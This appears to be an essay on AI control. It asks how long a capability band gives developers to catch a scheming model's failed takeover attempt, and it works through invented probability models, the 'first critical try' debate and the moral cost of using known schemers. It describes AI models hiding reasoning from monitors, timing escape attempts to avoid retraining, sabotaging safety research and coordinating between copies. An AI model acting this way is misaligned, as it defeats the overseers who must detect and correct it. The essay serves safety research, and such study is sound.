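OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection that are meant to reduce dependence on any one of them. But it acknowledges that monitoring depends on how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If a model learned to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, several layers could weaken at once, because the monitors, the people testing its alignment and those investigating it after a catch would all have less evidence.

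### The moral cost of using a known schemer

The 2024 essay on catching models red-handed addressed only whether continued use could be made safe for people. A few months later, one of its authors said they regretted that it had not also called the practice somewhat morally dubious. A model's scheming against the people who run it makes it more plausible that the model is unhappy with its situation. The author wished they had thought about this more before anyone used the plan.

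In *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, Shlegeris finds deploying known schemers more dubious if the models never consented to the work. He does not think AI control is necessarily immoral, but he expects companies to be pretty negligent about the welfare and rights of AI systems.

The objection depends on whether the model has welfare. Scheming does not establish that it does, since a system might pursue aims that conflict with its developer's without feeling anything. But if the model does have interests, a developer who learns from its attempts could harm them by repeatedly deceiving it to see what it would do and then training away the aims it was trying to protect.

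Shlegeris also suggests that a model might be more willing to make a deal once its developer can prove that it was scheming. The developer could offer the model something it wants in return for honest work or information about its plans. This would answer part of the moral objection if the model could refuse and the developer kept its promises. The developer would still have to decide how far to trust a model it had just caught being deceptive.

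## How a narrow range weakens the plan

A developer that catches a model still needs time to prove what happened, repair its safeguards and learn from later catches. The developer has only as long as models take to cross the capability band. That time could be short because the band is narrow, or because models improve a great deal within weeks.

In the LessWrong forum discussion *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, the person who posed the question argued that the range of capability is very narrow, with hardly any AI systems strong enough to do frightening damage yet weak enough to fail at a takeover. Another participant thought this plausible if frightening damage means taking over a country, but not if it means killing many people or scaring those who hear about it. The disagreement is partly about where the range begins. A developer that will act only on a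 failed takeover has a much narrower range to work with than one that will act on a proven theft.

### The effect on each premise

The plan needs a misaligned model to make an attempt while the attempt can still fail. A narrow range gives the model fewer chances to do so, and it can remove early attempts altogether by making waiting more attractive. In the earlier example, a model with a 15% chance each month of losing its aims acted at once because its better opportunity was a year away. If that opportunity is six weeks away, the model has a 78% chance of keeping its aims until then. Waiting is then worth about 0.7, compared with 0.2 for acting now, so the model waits.

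If the band is short because developers are replacing their models faster, this effect is weaker. Retraining is one of the main threats to a model's aims, and a year's worth of retraining done in six weeks may threaten them about as much as the same retraining spread over the year.

The person who asked the LessWrong question thought there was only about a 5% chance that a system inside the range would try to escape even though it would probably fail. The other participant was more hopeful, and saw only perhaps a 10–20% chance that AI systems would be so united in their aims that people would see nothing frightening except a failed takeover.

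Developers often need several chances to notice an attempt. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble on at least four occasions in 2026 before the company connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. A six-week band that opened with the first of those signs, on about 26 May, would have closed on about 7 July, 12 days before the alert that led OpenAI to make the connection.

A narrow range also leaves little time to re-examine old evidence. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* recommends testing old AI models again with new auditing tools. If the new tools catch more misbehaviour in a model that hasn't changed, the earlier audits must have missed it. But researchers have to build the better tools first, and AI development may have moved past the range by the time they finish.

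A narrow range gives a laboratory fewer suspicious acts from which to prove that a model is scheming. In the earlier example, a laboratory that began with a 10% estimate of scheming reached 53% after one suspicious act and needed three independent acts to reach 99%. If the range ends after one act, the laboratory has to decide at roughly even odds. There is almost no chance of proving scheming from chronic failures, because a developer that needs 73 weak pieces of evidence and finds ten a month will take more than seven months to collect them.

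A developer that keeps using the model also needs to catch enough attempts to learn from them. Shlegeris's low estimate is that this takes ten catches. If a model makes two attempts a month and its developer catches 30% of them, reaching ten takes almost 17 months. He thinks a single example could be nearly enough if it revealed a signal that copies of the model use to coordinate, but a developer can't count on that. A company can switch a model off far faster than it can learn to use it safely, so a narrow range favours withdrawing the model over keeping it.

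The developer also has to catch a misaligned model and use what it learns to improve its safeguards before any model can make an unrecoverable attempt. When models improve quickly, the next one may be nearly ready by the time the developer catches the current one. If improving the safeguards takes two months and the next model arrives in one month, the new safeguards won't be ready for it.

### How many useful attempts a band leaves

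A simple model shows how quickly a shorter band reduces the chance of a useful catch. The numbers are invented, and only the pattern matters. Suppose a misaligned model makes two attempts a month, evenly spaced, and its developer has a 30% chance of catching each. The developer recognises a caught attempt at once and needs one month to respond. A catch in the last month of the band comes too late, so the number of useful attempts is

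*N* = *a* × (*T* − *R*),

where *a* is the number of attempts a month, *T* is the length of the band in months and *R* is the time needed to respond. If *c* is the chance of catching each attempt, the chance of at least one timely catch is

1 − (1 − *c*)ᴺ.

A six-month band leaves ten useful attempts and a 97% chance of catching the model in time. A band of a month and a half is a quarter as long, but it leaves only one useful attempt and a 30% chance, because the response still takes a month. A one-month band leaves no useful attempts.

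| Length of the band | Useful attempts | Chance of a timely catch | Chance if the response takes two weeks | Chance if the safeguards may share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 22 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 50% |
| 6 months | 10 | 97% | 98% | 50% |
| 3 months | 4 | 76% | 83% | 49% |
| 1½ months | 1 | 30% | 51% | 30% |
| 1 month | 0 | 0% | 30% | 0% |

A faster response hardly matters when the range lasts six months, but it makes a large difference when the range is short. If the range and the response each last one month, better monitoring can't substitute for a faster response, because even a developer that catches every attempt will respond too late.

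The last column shows what happens when failures to detect attempts are correlated. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the safeguards can't detect this model's method at all and a 50% chance that they catch 60% of its attempts. The chance of catching any single attempt is still 30%, but the chance of catching at least one in ten is only 50%, and another six months would barely raise it. More time helps only if the developer uses it to look for attempts in a different way.

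A patient model has a similar effect. If the model does nothing for the first four months of a six-month band and then makes two attempts a month, only two attempts come early enough for a catch to be useful, so the chance of a timely catch falls from 97% to 51%. The chance is also 51% if the model makes one attempt every two and a half months from the start.

The model also includes no delay between an attempt and its discovery. OpenAI took at least 55 days to recognise that its agents had reached the internet in May. With a delay that long, a six-month band leaves six useful attempts and an 88% chance of catching one in time, while a three-month band leaves no useful attempts.

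Developers don't know how long the band will last, and planning for the average length makes the plan look safer than it is. Suppose a developer thinks the band is equally likely to last one month or six. The average is three and a half months, which would leave five useful attempts and an 83% chance of a timely catch. But the chance is 0% if the band lasts one month and 97% if it lasts six, which averages to about 49%.

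All these figures assume that the response works and that no competitor's model passes the upper threshold first, so they are upper limits on what the plan can achieve under the other assumptions.

### The dispute over the first critical try

Catching a misaligned model in time is valuable only if the lessons people learn from it still apply to the models that come after the narrow range. Whether they do is the main issue in a long argument about Yudkowsky's claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try.

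In a 2026 essay, Yudkowsky complained that people keep mistaking this claim for the claim that nobody can learn anything from earlier AI systems. He says he never argued that people should ignore experiments or work everything out from theory. He accepts that people can learn something from earlier failures, but he doesn't think they can learn enough. He suggested the name "Irretrievability Problem" to make the point harder to misread.

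Some of his examples come from space travel. NASA could test the Mars Observer probe on Earth and had experience of earlier probes, but it lost contact with the probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The tests on Earth had not reproduced those 11 months in space.

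The Viking 1 lander is a closer parallel to a plan built on catching and correcting mistakes. Its engineers designed it to receive software updates on Mars. In November 1982, they sent an update to help its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. Similarly, a developer can't rely on its monitoring to reveal a mistake that has disabled the monitoring.

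Yudkowsky argues that people can only experiment safely on AI models that are too weak to take over, and that a model that reasons well, unlike a space probe, will know whether it is too weak. He compares this to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether you could trust them with a billion. They may repay the ten dollars because it isn't worth stealing.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he expects people to learn a lot from experiments and failures before it. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, points out that models may start behaving deceptively before they are any good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods.

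In discussing how to catch models that attempt a takeover, Carlsmith notes that people can learn from any failure they survive. He adds that they sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, usually by practising in safer conditions similar enough to the real ones. He thinks the real worry is that no safe conditions will be similar enough for AI, perhaps because the models are actively working against the people studying them. He treats that as a separate claim that needs its own argument.

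Greenblatt said in reply to Yudkowsky's essay that the disagreement had to be quantitative. It is about how much of what people learn from weaker models transfers to stronger ones, and he didn't think the essay's arguments could settle that.

Let *h* be the share of a catch's protective value that still holds past the band. Suppose the first model capable of a takeover would have a 20% chance of carrying one out if nobody had learned anything from a catch, and a timely catch would cut that risk by 90% if all its lessons carried over. If *P* is the chance of a timely catch, the remaining risk is 20% × (1 − *P* × 0.9 × *h*).

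| Share of the lesson that carries over | Risk with a six-month band | Risk with a band of a month and a half |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2.5% | 14.6% |
| Half | 11.3% | 17.3% |
| A tenth | 18.3% | 19.5% |

These numbers are also invented, but they show why people who agree about the facts can disagree about the plan. Someone who thinks most lessons carry over will want a wider range and better monitoring, while someone who thinks a tenth of them do will see little point in either, since even a near-certain catch lowers the risk by less than two percentage points.

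Some lessons probably carry over to later models much better than others. If an attempt exposes a software flaw, fixing the flaw closes that route to every later model. If it leads to a law, or a company learns from it how to shut a model down in an hour, those gains hold whatever the next model's goals are. But evidence that a training method made a model safe may carry over badly, since a model that behaves well because an attempt would fail loses that reason once an attempt could succeed.

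It also matters whether investigators find the cause. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the fire to a probable cause, worn wiring near a leaking coolant line, and to see how the pure oxygen in the cabin had made it worse, so they could change the design. OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for either of its October incidents, so it can make those acts harder but can't be sure it has removed whatever led to them.

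In *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, a dialogue between Greenblatt and a more sceptical participant, the sceptic argued that training a model not to repeat a failed deception would also teach it to deceive better. Greenblatt agreed that some of this would probably happen. He proposed using the caught attempts to train the monitor rather than the model, at least until the monitor was much better. That seems sensible, but a developer that keeps catching the same model will be under pressure to train the behaviour away.

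Researchers could estimate part of *h* by developing safeguards on one generation of models and testing them on the next. If a detector lost a tenth of its accuracy with each generation, they would have some idea of how quickly their findings go out of date. But they can't test the last step, to a model that really could take over, and Yudkowsky's objection is mainly about that step. A band narrow in capability might help slightly here, because the last model that people caught would be almost as capable as the first dangerous one. Knowledge of its abilities should therefore carry over well, even if knowledge of its motives does not.

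Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected to another of his examples, the French defences that failed against Germany in 1940, because the German attack also had only one chance and it worked. One reader argued that getting a single try doesn't make a war especially hard to win, since each side only has to make fewer mistakes than its opponent. This resembles Greenblatt and Shlegeris's point that a scheming model also can't risk failing. But the same reader doubted that a failed takeover would lead people to take lasting measures against later ones. If that is right, one model's failure may only delay the next model's attempt, whereas people lose permanently if they lose once.

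Passing the first critical try also doesn't end the danger, as Carlsmith notes, because developers may then build stronger models. If each of 20 successive generations carried an independent 2% risk, the total risk would be about 33%. Lessons learned from models in the narrow range would have to keep working for models increasingly different from them.

### Ways to gain time

Catching a model during testing would help with the need for an early attempt, because the developer could learn about the model's aims before relying on it. Redwood Research considers this the safest time to catch a model. If testing drew out three attempts and the developer had a 30% chance of catching each, it would have a 66% chance of catching at least one before deployment.

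Redwood Research is unsure whether developers are more likely to catch models before deployment or during it, since rare circumstances turn up more often in real use and a model may recognise a test. As a compromise, developers can turn some real deployment tasks into staged opportunities to escape. This takes less work than inventing tests from scratch, but staged tests provide weaker evidence. The approach is also limited because testing a model that has already passed the upper threshold is itself a critical try if the test environment might not contain it.

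Deciding in advance what to do would shorten the response. It can also reduce the time spent on proof, if the company agrees beforehand which evidence is enough for a pause. Under OpenAI's rule, for example, staff should pause activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. But false alarms would also stop work. If one a month did so for two days, the company would lose nearly 7% of its time. That loss might be worthwhile if the band lasted a month and a half, since halving a one-month response raises the chance of a timely catch from 30% to 51%. A faster response would help very little if the band lasted years, but the company wouldn't know how long it had.

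Governments also take time to respond. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, another LessWrong discussion, suggests designing demonstrations of dangerous behaviour early and asking politicians or military leaders to agree beforehand that a successful one would require action. This would make it harder for them to raise their standard of proof afterwards, although nothing would force them to keep their word. IST's *Q&A*, an interview with three researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a framework for monitoring signs of lost control and warning policymakers before the loss becomes irreversible. The framework helps only if those policymakers have the power to act on the warning.

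Better defences outside the laboratory would raise the upper threshold and allow more time for every other step. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) takes the most optimistic position on this. It argues that detection is more important than prevention and that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, though it deliberately states its points in their strongest form, without caveats. If it is right, building a superintelligence would not by itself end the range in which the plan can work. Yudkowsky and Soares hold nearly the opposite view, that people have essentially lost once they face a rogue superintelligence.

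Defences take years to build and depend on hospitals, banks and governments as well as AI companies. They may also come to rely on other powerful AI systems, which would bring back the risk of a coordinated takeover. Carlsmith suggests relying where possible on AI tools that don't pursue goals, on technology whose workings people can check, and on kinds of defence that are naturally easier than attack. These would raise the threshold without adding AI systems that could join a takeover.

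Slower progress would make the band last longer without changing its width in capability. If progress took twice as long, a band of a month and a half would last three months, and the chance of catching a misaligned model in time would rise from 30% to 76%. Slowing down helps with more of the premises than any other change considered here, because people would have more time to notice, investigate and respond. Greenblatt said in the dialogue that seriously restricting the growth of AI systems immediately would probably be better, if it were viable. Slowing down would delay the benefits of more capable AI, and it would be difficult to get every leading developer to do it together.

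Finally, a developer could use the models inside the band to make later ones safer. Redwood Research calls a system transformatively useful if it could substantially reduce the risk from later systems. Greenblatt listed several possible uses in the dialogue. People could try to make such models trustworthy enough to be given control, or have them develop ways to align or control stronger models. A group with these models could also work with governments, using its advantage to keep anyone from building more powerful ones for a long time.

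This would make it easier to finish before an unrecoverable attempt, and could raise *h* if the models discovered why earlier ones had misbehaved. The sceptic in the dialogue worried that nobody had a concrete plan for the work, and that companies would mainly use the controlled models to build more capable ones. Greenblatt agreed that developers should have a plan and start the work early. He also warned that scheming models might aim for capability research to outpace safety research, so a developer that didn't guard against sabotage could do especially badly.

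Using the models for research gains time only if they speed up safety work more than capability work, or if people agree to use them mostly for safety. Suppose they double the pace of both. A six-month band then lasts three months, and safety researchers complete as much as they would have in six. But board meetings and disagreements between a company and its regulator take as long as before. On the earlier assumptions, halving the band cuts the chance of catching a misaligned model in time from 97% to 76%.

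EleutherAI has modelled this contest numerically. In the model, people and cooperative AI systems produce more AI labour and better monitoring, but some of what they produce accidentally turns out uncooperative. The uncooperative part can reproduce itself and get better at hiding. With EleutherAI's best guesses for the present and no change of course, about 25% of AI labour ends up uncooperative, and small changes to the assumptions lead to a complete takeover. Several of the most important quantities are very uncertain, so the 25% figure is a weak forecast. The model's sensitivity to small changes is more informative, because it suggests that a modest improvement in monitoring, or a modest fall in accidental misalignment, could matter a great deal. EleutherAI also proposes estimating how long important lessons take to learn, which a developer would need to know to judge whether a range is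 wide enough.

### A wide range without attempts or responses

A wide range gives the developer more time, but the plan also depends on the model making an attempt that can be caught and on somebody being willing to act on it. If a model waits until it can make an attempt the developer couldn't recover from, a range lasting ten years produces no more catches than one lasting a month. The developer would have longer to discover the model's aims by other means, such as better tools for examining its internal activity, but would no longer be relying on catching the model in the act.

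The developer's response matters just as much. Suppose that only one catch in five leads the developer to act, so each attempt has a 6% chance of being caught and acted on. A six-month band then gives a 46% chance of a timely response instead of 97%, and a year-long band gives only 74%. If the developer never acts on a catch, the chance is zero however long the band lasts.

Extra time might also make people less likely to act. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists what an event needs to produce an effective response. It must happen early enough, make a strong impression over a short period, and surprise people. People must also blame AI for it and want to restrain AI development as a result, and a workable policy must be ready. In a long band, incidents may worsen so gradually that each seems only slightly worse than the last, and a break-in that would have shocked people in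 January may look routine by December.

The essay's examples show how even a very harmful event can fail as a warning. A pandemic caused with AI's help would certainly get attention, but investigators might never establish that AI was involved. Governments might then focus on the disease while AI development continued at nearly the same pace, or even invest more in AI to develop treatments. A cyberattack on power or water supplies would probably be easier to attribute, but it could lead mainly to demand for AI-based defence. The essay calls for an immediate halt to the development of more general AI capabilities, and anyone who wants that has a reason to discourage waiting for warnings. The concern about attribution still applies to anyone who hopes a disaster will convince others.

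Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of a warning that people mostly failed to use. Before COVID-19, experts had worried that a laboratory accident might cause a pandemic. Researchers could not agree afterwards on whether one had caused COVID-19, but the possibility was serious enough to justify stopping the riskiest virus experiments. As of August 2025, such research was continuing around the world with few restrictions.

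Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which included overthrowing the government of Iraq, a country largely unconnected with the attacks. Some officials already wanted to do that, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people who want a shock to lead to restrictions on AI need supporters in government and a plan ready before it comes. The example also shows the danger of relying on a shock, since the policy that is ready when it arrives may have little to do with what caused it.
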